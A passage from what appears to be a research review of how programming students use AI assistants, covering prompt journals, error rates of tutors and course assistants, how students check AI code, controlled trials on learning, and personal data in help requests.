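| Evidence from the student's own system, with a question or suspected cause | 12.4% |
| Design options or constraints to explore | 23.6% |

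Most prompts contained some of the student's own thinking. The share that included evidence from the student's own system rose from 6% in the first week of the journals to 25% in the last, as students got systems working that could then go wrong.

The same students also behaved differently from one prompt to the next. Among the 27 who kept their journals most regularly, differences between students accounted for about a third of the variation, and the rest was between prompts by the same student. Twenty-one handed the assistant a whole problem at least once, but this was the most common kind of prompt for only six. A student who drifts through one exercise may therefore work carefully on the next.

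Students delegated somewhat more in weeks with deadlines (19.8% of prompts) than in other weeks (13.3%), but the difference could be due to chance when the researchers accounted for some students writing many more prompts than others.

The 5.3% figure for stated constraints is uncertain. A second researcher independently classified 261 of the prompts and counted 29 as stating constraints that the first had classified as exploring design options. If the second researcher was right, students stated constraints about three times as often as the table shows. The two agreed completely on which prompts delegated the whole problem, so the figure for that category describes the journals more reliably.

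The figure may still understate how much students delegated. They chose which conversations to record, and may have been least likely to include those in which they had contributed nothing. On the other hand, the researchers judged each prompt alone, so a bare "fix it" counted as delegation even if the student had explained the fault carefully one message earlier. The course used tools that require little conventional programming, and it taught students how to use AI, so the percentages may not apply to a first programming course.

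These figures also can't be compared directly with Hamburg's, where 62% of messages asked for code. A student who pastes in an error message and asks for a fix counts as requesting code under the Hamburg scheme but may count as supplying evidence under the Sydney one. Neither scheme records whether the student had tried to understand the error first.

### Wrong instructions in a Scratch lesson

Recent assistants can still be unreliable on very simple programs. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) describes a December 2025 study of 23 German children aged 9 to 13 who had taken only six programming lessons. They worked on tasks in Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks, with help from a Gemini model that talked to them and could see their screens. The researchers instructed the model to act as a tutor and not to reveal solutions.

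Of the tutor's 1,170 spoken replies about the tasks, 19.7% contained an incorrect instruction. For example, it gave a direction that pointed left when the child needed one that pointed down. More often, the tutor missed the children's errors. It gave 603 replies when there was an error to address, and overlooked the error in 61.5% of them. Several of those replies could concern the same uncorrected mistake, so the tutor did not necessarily miss that share of the children's mistakes.

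The tutor had done far better when an adult tested it beforehand with typical mistakes, overlooking the error in only 15.7% of relevant replies. The adult described one error at a time in a quiet room. The children's contributions had a median length of six words, and the most common was "yes". In one exchange, a child said "yes" and the tutor confirmed that the blocks were correctly nested, although the screen showed that they weren't. Jacobs and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misread the screen, misheard the children or failed for some other reason. Still, the gap suggests that an assistant shouldn't be judged by how well it answers an expert.

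Almost all the replies were easy to understand, and 95.8% made it clear what to do next, so the children had little sign from the presentation that anything was wrong. They had heard in a video that the tutor could be wrong. Even so, 9 of the 23 said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only 7 said they had noticed mistakes or nonsense. Some children corrected the tutor during the lesson, 54 times in all, though some corrections were about its pace or tone. One child complained to someone else about telling the tutor that the program wasn't working and being told that was great.

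The children worked slowly, and only one got past the second of the eight tasks. The study had no group without a tutor, so it can't show how much of the delay was due to wrong instructions. Most ratings of the tutor's replies also came from the children's own teacher, who had helped design the study.

### Rare errors in a course assistant

Errors were much rarer in the GPT-4 course assistant that Liu and colleagues studied in 2024, occurring in 2.17% of 600 answers. The assistant answered typed questions, while the Scratch tutor had to interpret speech and a changing screen. But students in the three courses asked more than 20,000 questions that term, so a similar rate overall would mean more than 400 wrong answers.

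Nearly half of the errors in the sample were calculation mistakes, and the rest were misunderstandings of concepts. In one answer, the final multiplication gave almost twice the correct result, which a student could have caught with a calculator. In another, the assistant misapplied the formula for the average time a computer takes to fetch data from memory. A student could catch that mistake only by already knowing the formula, which is probably what they were asking about.

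The assistant's web page warned that answers might be incorrect, but the logs don't show whether students checked them. About 31% of conversations ended after a single question and answer. Some of those students may have tested the answer elsewhere and found it right, and others may have copied a wrong one into their homework.

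## What students say about relying and checking

Researchers can use surveys, interviews and diaries to find out what students did with an answer after the chat ended. The main weakness of these methods is that students can report only the checks they remember and the errors they noticed.

### Use, errors and checks in recent surveys

About nine in ten computing students, or more, now use AI assistants. The share was 87.8% at Tartu, and *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) reports that 61 of 68 undergraduates in a computer security class (89.7%) had used AI programming tools. Those 61 had all been programming for at least two years, but use among beginners looks similar. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course in which almost all students used AI for at least part of each assignment. Most used it to debug or explain code, and only 27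 of the 92 surveyed said it wrote code for them.

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, quote a rate of 80.5% for one project-based course, but the figure comes from a 2024 study by Keuning and colleagues, whose title refers to several computing courses. An and Wang also ran their own surveys in data science courses at Drexel University, including graduate courses. At the start of term, 75% of 48 respondents had used AI for debugging, 67% for understanding concepts and 56% for reviewing their work. Using an assistant to check work is a problem if the work also came from an assistant.

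Figures on wrong answers are much scarcer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, reports that 30.99% of students who programmed with language models had encountered incorrect outputs, and that 80.28% found the responses fell short of their expectations. Both numbers come from a 2024 study by Liu and Yang of courses in system modelling and simulation, where students programmed in MATLAB. The percentages are consistent with 22 and 57 students out of 71, so they probably describe one small group in a specialised subject, using models that are now out of date, rather than students in general.

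A search found no 2025 or 2026 survey that asked university programming students this question. The nearest recent figure is from the Scratch lesson, where 7 of 23 children said they had noticed mistakes or nonsense. Such figures count only the errors people notice, so a student who accepted every wrong answer would report none. A third-year student quoted in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) admitted that they "probably don't register" how often AI is incorrect.

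The search also found no recent survey that gives the share of programming students who verify answers. An and Wang write that novices verify least often, but the paper they cite compared students' code explanations with a language model's. The best recent evidence comes from engineering. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) asked students at Boston University what, if anything, they did to check whether an AI response was correct. Students answered in their own words and could describe more than one check.

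| What students described | Start of term (100 students) | End of term (99 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem again themselves | 25 | 30 |
| Following the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Comparing with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Comparing with online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Checking very little, or only sometimes | 5 | 12 |

Independent checks became more common over the term, but so did barely checking at all. New users may account for part of the second increase. The share of students who had never used AI for mechanics fell from 33% at the start of term to 6% at the end, so some of those who checked little in May might have had nothing to check in January. The numbers are also approximate, because Geng and colleagues used language models to sort the answers into categories and did not compare the results with human judgements.

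Students who say in surveys that they over-rely on AI usually mean that they use it too much or learn too little from it, not that they accept a large share of its wrong answers. The feeling may still matter. For *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues surveyed 158 students in an intermediate Python course at the University of Michigan in autumn 2023. Students who felt they relied on AI too much were less confident in their own programming later in the course, but how much they used it was not linked to their later confidence. Low self-confidence can also push people towards an assistant, so the cause could run either way.

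### What each check would miss

Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Without Doing*, asked 14 students from introductory programming courses at the University of Southern California how they verified AI code. The most common answer was running and testing it, followed by reviewing it line by line and comparing it with documentation. More formal checks are not routine even among researchers who program. Of those O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, 33.6% regularly used code review and 28.7% regularly used unit tests, which are small automatic checks on one part of a program.

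The table below lists the checks students describe, roughly from least effort to most, and how well each would catch the main kinds of wrong answer. The order can vary, since a student may find it quicker to ask a second model than to work out an expected result by hand.

| Check | Code that crashes or won't compile | Code with the wrong output | Working code for the wrong task | Wrong explanation |
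|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looks right | Often misses it | Often misses it | Misses it if the student misread the task | Often misses it |
| It runs | Catches it, if the faulty line runs | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't test it |
| It gives the expected output | Catches it | Catches it only on an input that exposes the fault | Catches it only if the expected output comes from the assignment | Catches it only if the student turns the claim into code |
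| Another model agrees | Misses it if both models overlook the fault | Misses it if both models overlook the fault | Misses it if both models receive the same misreading | Misses it if both models share the error |
| The student traces or rewrites it | Usually catches it | Catches it if the student can follow the code | Misses it unless the student rereads the task | Catches it only if the student consults another source or tests the claim |

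In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026) interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo in autumn 2024. The students had taken at least one programming course and had just finished an open-ended project simulating a physical system of their choice. Most of them used GPT-4o. Everyone who generated code inspected it, but many quickly looked for the elements they expected instead of following the logic. One student said he asked only for things he knew something about, so he could often tell from how the code looked when it wasn't quite right.

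That limit is sensible, and a glance may be enough for a few lines that the student could have written. But a glance is unlikely to catch the Auckland double count, because the code has the loop, comparison and counter that a student would expect. The limit is also easy to overstep. Another Oslo student had ChatGPT translate a complex program from C++ to Python. He followed most of the result, but one part used mathematics he didn't know, so he "just had to trust" the AI on it.

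The students were much warier of AI on physics than on programming, and they confirmed factual claims with textbooks or teaching staff. But simulations involve both physics and code, and one student repeatedly asked ChatGPT why his model of a fusion reactor didn't work when the problem was that he had left out one of the fields, which he could have found on Wikipedia. Of the 19 students, 12 took substantial shortcuts when debugging, such as pasting in the whole program and asking for a fix.

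Most of the Oslo students ran their programs and compared the results with theory, online sources or their intuition. Comparing results with known values from physics is a fairly strong check because those values come from outside the conversation with the AI. But some students stopped once a result looked plausible. One accepted ChatGPT's version because it worked and he had already spent a lot of time on the problem, though he never understood how it differed from his own faulty one.

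Only one student wrote automatic tests, and he had ChatGPT write them for him. He was pleased with the tests, but he had also left much of the modelling to ChatGPT, and his results were incorrect. If an assistant misinterprets a problem, the tests it writes can easily contain the same mistake.

Some students ask the assistant to explain its code and then judge the code by that explanation. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes the same habit among scientists and points out that it is circular. If the code rests on a misreading of the task, the explanation probably will too.

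Asking a second model is a more independent check, though how much more depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Cassee and colleagues held focus groups with eight student teams at the University of Victoria in Canada, after a term-long project in autumn 2025 to design and build a web application. The students were in their third year, but 20 of the 43 in the study had never done any web development. When the moderator asked how they checked AI's information while stuck, one participant said that one of the first things they did, because of time pressure, was try a different model, but it "kept giving similar answers".

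Another participant had better luck with a second model. The first kept proposing fixes for a database request that failed because of a wrongly formatted time, and none of them worked. The second found the cause immediately, and the student could check its answer by running the request again.

AI assistants can agree on a wrong answer. On the Tartu exam, all five gave the same wrong answer about constants in Java interfaces, so a student who consulted every one of them would have become more certain of a false claim. Suppose one model is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and a second repeats 5 of those mistakes and disagrees with 9 of the first model's 90 right answers. The two then agree on 86 questions, and 5 of those shared answers are wrong. The chance of an error is about 6% when they agree, only slightly lower than the first model's overall rate of 10%.

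The most demanding check is to trace through the code or rewrite it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, quotes a student who rewrote pieces of AI code and made sure to understand them before using them. Some Oslo students did the same. Those who inspected code most closely also generated little of it, so they had a manageable amount to check.

This check depends on knowledge that beginners may lack. One Victoria student reviewed all the AI's code and could fix any problems because they had already worked with almost the same tools in a job placement. Another team accepted whatever the AI produced until the project failed badly just before the first deadline. All its members then had to spend three hours watching tutorials on NestJS, the project's framework, before they could judge the code. They concluded that AI could not handle NestJS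 without more guidance from them.

A student can trace code carefully and still miss that it solves the wrong problem. The Auckland student who mistook a sorting exercise for a reversal could have traced the program perfectly and found that it did exactly what they had asked for. To catch the mistake, they had to reread the assignment. That takes a minute or two, but it isn't among the checks that students in Hak and colleagues' study named most often.

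### Errors that surface later

Ahmad's study explains what may happen when students skip these checks in a longer project. It draws on 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams for eight weeks on an app with features such as mood tracking and a leaderboard. The diaries did not count towards their grades.

The paper's main idea is "comprehension debt", the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to change that code safely. The term is modelled on technical debt, the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. Comprehension debt can build up even if the code is good and passes every test, because the gap is in the team's knowledge. One student had accepted code that worked at first, then struggled to understand even its simplest syntax when it needed changing.

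Ahmad calls one source of this debt "verification bypass":

1. A student asks for code that they don't know enough to judge.
2. The code appears to work, so the student adds it to the project without checking it against anything else.
3. The team builds more features on top of it.
4. The fault shows up when the program runs, and the team has to find it among everything added since.

Ahmad concludes that finding the fault at this stage takes substantially more work than checking the code at the start. This is plausible, but nobody timed the work. The diary entry quoted to illustrate late discovery isn't a clear example. Its writer got a long, useless solution from ChatGPT and solved the problem with teammates instead, so the writer may well have spotted the bad answer at once.

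Some of the Victoria students' accounts fit the pattern better. One described code with problems that nobody knew about until they ran into them. The AI kept adding workarounds instead of repairing the cause, until the code was "a fix on top of a fix". Another student tried to solve a configuration error with AI and left the team with a much bigger problem. These accounts don't include timings, so they can't provide a value for *L*, the loss from a missed fault in the checking rule.

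The search also found no study that measured *c*, the time novices take to check an assistant's suggestions. Clover's logs come closest, but the pauses they record aren't necessarily checks.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) timed 35 students, academic staff and professional developers on a related task. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with a chat model, and read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked participants to find them.

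On average, participants finished searching for faults in 20% less time in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with the model, and they found 11% more of the faults. In the checking rule, generated code therefore has a higher *c* and a lower *q*, the chance that a check finds the fault. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. But all participants knew they were looking for faults, whereas a student with a new suggestion doesn't know whether it has any. Participants also wrote the program significantly faster with the model, which may more than make up for a slower check.

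Experienced developers provide another rough comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), screen recordings of 44 tasks showed that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In the same study, 75% of developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code. A beginner would probably take longer to read the same code and understand less of it.

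### Why stated checking and recorded behaviour differ

The experiments suggest that students catch fewer wrong answers than they should if most run their code and many read it. Hak and colleagues recorded their 14 students thinking aloud during three programming tasks, and found mismatches between how the students intended to use AI, how they used it and how they saw their own behaviour. One student asked for guidance on getting started, received a complete solution and spent nine minutes working with it. Hak and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Amoozadeh and colleagues in which 15 beginners often failed to verify ChatGPT's code.

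Some students may describe themselves too favourably, especially when a survey comes from their own course. In the Victoria focus groups, participants repeatedly denied letting AI decide how their systems were organised. Yet one student had written in a survey that they used AI to find out which files the system's backend needed and what to put in them. Those choices largely determine how a system is organised. Cassee and colleagues don't think the students were misrepresenting what they did. The students may not have recognised the decision as important, in which case even an honest answer would be wrong.

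When the moderator asked other students what they did with AI information they couldn't validate, one said they would try to keep going and another said, "Cross your fingers." Four others nodded. A survey with only the study's closed questions would have missed this problem, because almost all respondents agreed that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals.

Differences between tasks and questions probably explain some of the mismatch. Surveys cover general habits, while recordings capture an hour or less of one person's work, and Shakiba and Chaffey's journals show how much a student can vary from one prompt to the next. Students and researchers may also understand a question differently. In the first programming course that allowed AI, fewer than a third of students said it wrote code for them, although keystroke records show more pasting than in earlier terms, when AI was banned.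 A student who pastes in a broken program and copies back the repaired version may call that debugging, while a researcher might count it as generated code. The keystroke records don't show where pasted text came from, so they can't settle the question.

The best-supported explanation is that students do check, but their checks are too weak. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment also tested answers, and still missed many of the incorrect ones. The Oslo students did inspect AI's code, as they said, but many only gave it a quick look. Researchers who ask only whether students check will count that look as verification. They would learn more by asking which input students tried and how they knew what the result should be.

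A weak check may even do harm by making the student more confident. *Making the Invisible Visible* (2026) analyses software engineering students' journals of their work with AI and reports that they felt more confident about interactions in which they had verified something. The paper interprets this as a sign that students were learning to evaluate AI's output, which may be true of some. But a student who tests the Auckland double count only on an array without negatives has also verified something, and may become more confident in faulty code.

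## Controlled trials of what assistance does to learning

Learners often check an assistant's code poorly because they can't yet read or debug code well, and they improve at both mainly through practice. An assistant that writes and repairs code for them takes away some of that practice, so learners who rely on it may become less able to catch its errors than they would have been without it. Researchers can test part of this by randomly giving some learners an assistant, then testing everyone without one. The results of such trials from 2025 and 2026 range from a clear loss in learning to a clear gain.

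### What students remembered of their own programs

For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) recruited 59 first-year computing students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney and analysed the results of 55. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three short C functions of increasing difficulty. One group of 29 could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other 26 could search Google with its AI features switched off.

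The students answered the same ten open questions immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later, both times without seeing their code. Some covered general programming concepts and others covered details of the programs the students had submitted. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
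| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time on the three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The differences in scores, recall and ownership are all statistically significant. Bergh and Vassar did not test the difference in time.

Over the 48 hours, recall fell by about two points in the ChatGPT group and one point in the search group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. The gap was therefore already there when the session ended, so ChatGPT users seem to have learned less while they worked. Nobody took the quiz before the session, so this assumes that the two groups started with about the same knowledge. The gap could still grow or shrink over a term, because two days is a short time and the first quiz gave both groups practice in remembering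 the answers.

One question asked students to recall a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of the search group recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. But someone who pastes in a program has little reason to remember its exact wording, so this question partly measures whether students wrote the code themselves. Bergh and Vassar did not compare the groups on the general questions alone, which would have better shown what the students had learned about programming.

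Both groups rated the later tasks as harder, but between the first task and the third, mental effort on a nine-point scale rose by about 2.3 points in the search group and only 1.1 in the ChatGPT group. Three ChatGPT users finished the third task in under a minute.

Fifteen ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. These habits could affect learning quite differently, but Bergh and Vassar had not planned to compare them. One student asked ChatGPT for only questions and hints. The conversation became circular and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second task.

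### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

The trial that bears most directly on catching errors, reported in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), recruited 52 programmers who already wrote Python every week, rather than beginners. None had used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The research was part of a programme at Anthropic, which sells the coding assistant Claude, but the assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic's summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of them had been coding for at least seven years.

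Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between those averages. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the assistant.

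Scores differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. It does fit the pattern of errors during the tasks. The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. Those without AI also met many more errors from misusing Trio's central features, which the quiz later tested. Anthropic hypothesizes that the participants without AI got better at debugging because they had to resolve the errors themselves.

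Some people used the assistant and still did well. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
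| Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%.

The four participants who kept asking the assistant to debug or check their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. They behaved rather like the Hamburg students who kept reporting failures to a chatbot, except that this assistant could solve the tasks. Asking an assistant whether code is right gives the learner little practice at judging code, even though it may look like verification.

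These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who understood little of Trio would have had more errors to ask about and would probably have scored poorly anyway. Participants recorded typing out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the beginners who copied Copilot's suggestions character by character may not have learned much from this apparently careful habit.

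### Results from beginners

A trial in the Philippines had a result similar to UNSW's. Talandron-Felipe (2025) reported it in *Efficiency or Understanding?*, a paper from the International Conference on Computers in Education (ICCE). The trial randomly divided 30 second-year students at a rural state university into two groups. All had completed two programming courses, but a test showed they still had trouble combining what they had learned. They had two hours to write three programs, one of which had to find the second-largest number in a list. Half could use the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o in July 2025.

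The ChatGPT group produced 39 fully correct programs out of 45, compared with 28 for the group without ChatGPT. But on a 20-item test taken before and after the session, the ChatGPT group improved from 9.20 to 10.87, while the other group improved from 9.40 to 12.40. The difference in final scores was statistically significant (p = 0.04), though with only 15 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The students without ChatGPT could also consult their notes during the session, which may have helped them on the test.

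Students without ChatGPT usually wrote a small piece of code, tested it and then added more. Those with ChatGPT pasted in the whole problem, copied the answer and prompted it again if the program failed to meet a requirement. They later said they found it hard to debug the code on their own. They also struggled to write precise prompts in English, so vague requests probably led to some of the unsuitable programs they received.

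Other trials with beginners found no such loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices practised Python with or without Codex and took a test without it a day later. On code-writing tasks, the Codex group averaged 61.3% and the others 62.9%; on code-modifying tasks, the averages were 59.7% and 59.3%. Bergh and Vassar note that the groups did not differ significantly a week later either.

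*ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025) compared two sections of a first C course, with 27 students in total. One section used ChatGPT for an assignment on functions, and the other used it for an assignment on structures, which group related values together. After the functions assignment, the sections did not differ significantly on a short test of concepts. After the structures assignment, the section with ChatGPT did slightly better (p = 0.046). Students with ChatGPT also finished faster, taking about 8 minutes on functions and 14 on structures, compared with 40 and 32 for students without it.

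This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is harmless, because students had chosen their own sections and each test had only five questions. The paper's abstract also reports lower understanding of functions, which its results don't support, and a table lists 14 correct answers to one question from a section of 13 students.

Two studies of whole courses were also fairly positive. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), a massive online coding class offered some students GPT-4. The offer reduced engagement, but students who took it up did better on the exam. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), students who learned to program with language models from the start did about as well on a final exam as earlier students in several countries who had learned without them, and did 11% better at explaining code in plain English. This comparison was not randomised, and the earlier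 students differed in more than their use of AI.

Beginners can also learn from AI-generated material without a chatbot doing their exercises. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-written traces, which show step by step what a program does. Delft University of Technology students who used the traces did better on tests taken immediately afterwards, mainly on `while` loops, but University of Toronto students showed no overall difference.

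### Why the results differ

Some of the loss at UNSW may have come from ChatGPT users spending less time on the problems. They worked for about two thirds as long as the search group, and Bergh and Vassar could not separate the effect of less time from the effect of less thought.

A large trial outside programming found that AI assistance improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI spent the same time on average as the control group, but scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test afterward, where the control group averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

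AI users in that trial spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which is useful for learning facts about gene editing. The gain may not carry over to programming, because beginners who spend less time writing code may lose the part of the exercise that teaches them to program.

Time spent cannot explain all the differences between trials. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two groups took about equally long, but the AI group learned less. Students in Andleeb and colleagues' study saved much time with ChatGPT and showed no clear loss in learning.

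How people use the assistant seems to matter more. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted for students who had AI explain concepts but faded for those who had it write for them, although only 9% of AI users fell clearly into the second group. Yi, Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern among people learning Python (*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, 2026). They gave GPT-4o to 54 students during a lesson and an assignment, withheld it from another 27, and tested everyone without it.

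The 28 students who mostly copied GPT-4o's answers did not do significantly better on the exam than the group without it. The 16 who mostly tried each problem before asking, and the 5 who mostly checked or questioned the answers, tended to do better. But students who already knew more were more likely to use GPT-4o in these ways. Accounting for how students used GPT-4o reduced the link between prior knowledge and exam scores by about a third, so these habits may explain part of the stronger students' advantage.

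Good learners may simply choose good habits. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed trials in several subjects and found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. The effects tended to be better when people did more of the thinking themselves, but none of the trials randomly assigned how much of it they did. Researchers can randomly assign an assistant that gives hints instead of full solutions, but a student may still use hints passively or study a full solution closely.

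AI agents, a newer kind of tool, edit files directly, so the user mainly gives instructions and reviews the changes. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic code snippets. These students were not beginners either, averaging more than five years of coding experience.

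Agent users finished the game faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. Being able to inspect each change before accepting it did not make up for not having written the code. Among agent users, those with weaker web development skills submitted equally accurate games but understood them less well.

All participants then had to add features to their games using only the restricted chatbot. Agent users did slightly better because they started from more complete games. When Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the agent users did worse. The trials at UNSW and in the Philippines used chat windows, so they may understate how much learning beginners lose when they use an agent.

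### From less practice to missed errors

These trials compared people who had an assistant with people who had none or a more limited one. None of the trials varied whether the assistant's answers were correct, so any loss in learning they found comes from relying on an assistant and could occur even if every answer were correct.

The assistants in the main trials were mostly right. At UNSW, the tasks were within ChatGPT's ability, and students who hadn't given it the full instructions or starter code accounted for several of the lost marks. Yi and colleagues had meant to study students who corrected GPT-4o's mistakes, but it was so accurate on the Python assignment that they found no group that mainly did this. To measure the harm errors do, researchers have to vary the assistant's accuracy, as in the statistics experiment, where learners whose chatbot made mistakes had much lower practice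 scores.

Reliance and error may still be connected over time. The argument has three steps:

1. Learners who rely on an assistant meet and fix fewer errors.
2. With less practice, they become worse at debugging than they would otherwise have been.
3. When the assistant later makes a mistake, they are less likely to notice it.

There is fairly good evidence that an assistant reduces the number of errors people encounter. Shen and Tamkin counted errors directly, and Talandron-Felipe saw students send faults back to ChatGPT instead of debugging. In a much larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and identified likely AI use partly by fewer quick attempts to fix failing code. Those missing attempts therefore can't also serve as independent evidence of AI's effects.

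There is much less evidence that less practice leads to worse debugging. Only Shen and Tamkin reported a separate score for debugging, on a quiz taken minutes after the tasks. They did not assign the number of errors at random, and the AI group also spent less time writing code, so meeting fewer errors may not be what lowered its scores. One result from Balepur and colleagues is evidence against such an effect. Agent users did worse on most kinds of question about their code, but not clearly worse at predicting what would happen if part of it changed, which requires much the same reasoning as tracing a fault.

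None of these trials tested whether participants could later notice an assistant's mistakes. People answering debugging questions know that something is wrong, but a beginner reading the Auckland double count has no such warning. Oertel and colleagues' fault-finding experiment didn't test this either, because its participants also knew to look for faults. In Deutsch and Oca's study, frequent AI users were worse at judging AI solutions, but students with weaker judgement may have used AI more.

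If the argument is right, the problem could make itself worse. In the worked example of the checking rule, if lack of practice cut the share of faults a learner finds from 50% to 40%, the longest worthwhile check would fall from 2.2 minutes to 1.6. Fewer checks would be worth making, so the learner would get even less practice. Trust might also reduce checking, since Yi and colleagues found that students who used AI became less worried about inaccurate answers than students who did not.

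Wrong answers might even slow this process if learners notice and repair them. Many of the Auckland students considered such repairs good practice, though an unnoticed error would provide none. In a game theory course that Yi and colleagues also studied, 24 of the 158 students with GPT mostly found and corrected its mistakes, and these 24 did better on the exam than students without GPT. They may have been able to correct the mistakes because they already understood the material.

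A direct test would need two stages. Beginners would first practise for several weeks with no assistant, an accurate one, or one whose answers sometimes contained planted errors. Everyone would then use the same new assistant, and researchers would measure how many of its wrong answers they accepted. If reliance weakens error detection, those who practised with the accurate assistant should accept more wrong answers than those who practised alone.

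## Personal data given to assistants in education

A beginner who asks an assistant for help usually shows it the exercise, some code or an error message. This material may include details that identify the beginner or other people, and those details seldom help to fix the program. The beginner gives them away whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What a request for help contains

| What the learner supplies | What it can reveal |
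|---|---|
| Account details | Name, email address and, for a paid plan, billing details |
| Pasted code | A name or student number in the opening comment, passwords, keys for online services |
| Error messages and logs | The user name on the computer, folder names, addresses of private servers |
| Assignment files | The course and university, the teacher's unpublished exercises, teammates' names |
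| Chat history | What the learner doesn't understand, when they work, anything personal they mention |
| Keystrokes, screen or voice | How long the learner hesitates, what else is open, who else is in the room |

Students can easily overlook some of the personal data they share with assistants. When a Python program crashes, the error report includes the file's location. A student who pastes in a report containing `C:\Users\maria.keller\cs101\week3.py` shares a name and a course. A program that uses an online service may contain an API key, a secret string that works much like a password and may let anyone who obtains it use the service at the owner's expense. Tools that edit files directly can also read files the student never chose to paste.

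Learners also share other people's material. In a Greek classroom study, *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026) quote a student who uploaded a 500-page book from a sister's master's course and asked for a summary.

Chat histories can also contain students' private worries. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed ten computing students at a US university. One described typing "a long brain dump" to ChatGPT when computing and career worries became overwhelming, including fears that would be hard to share with a close friend. The students who preferred AI to human experts because it let them ask questions anonymously were anonymous to their teachers, but a provider can link every question to an account.

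A tutor that follows the work as it happens collects much more personal data. The Scratch tutor in Germany had access to children's voices and screens, and Clover recorded how each student responded to every suggestion. Researchers ran both in studies, but a commercial tutor would need similar records to detect that a learner was stuck.

Wrong answers probably increase the amount of personal data students give an assistant, because students may send another error log, another file or the text of the assignment with each attempt at a repair. Researchers in Hamburg and Auckland recorded repeated repair attempts but did not report how much personal data the messages contained, so this is an inference. The increase may often be small, since a student who pastes the same error three times reveals little new after the first. It is likely to be larger in a project, where the student may show the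 assistant more of the code after each failure.

### Concern on a rating scale and in open answers

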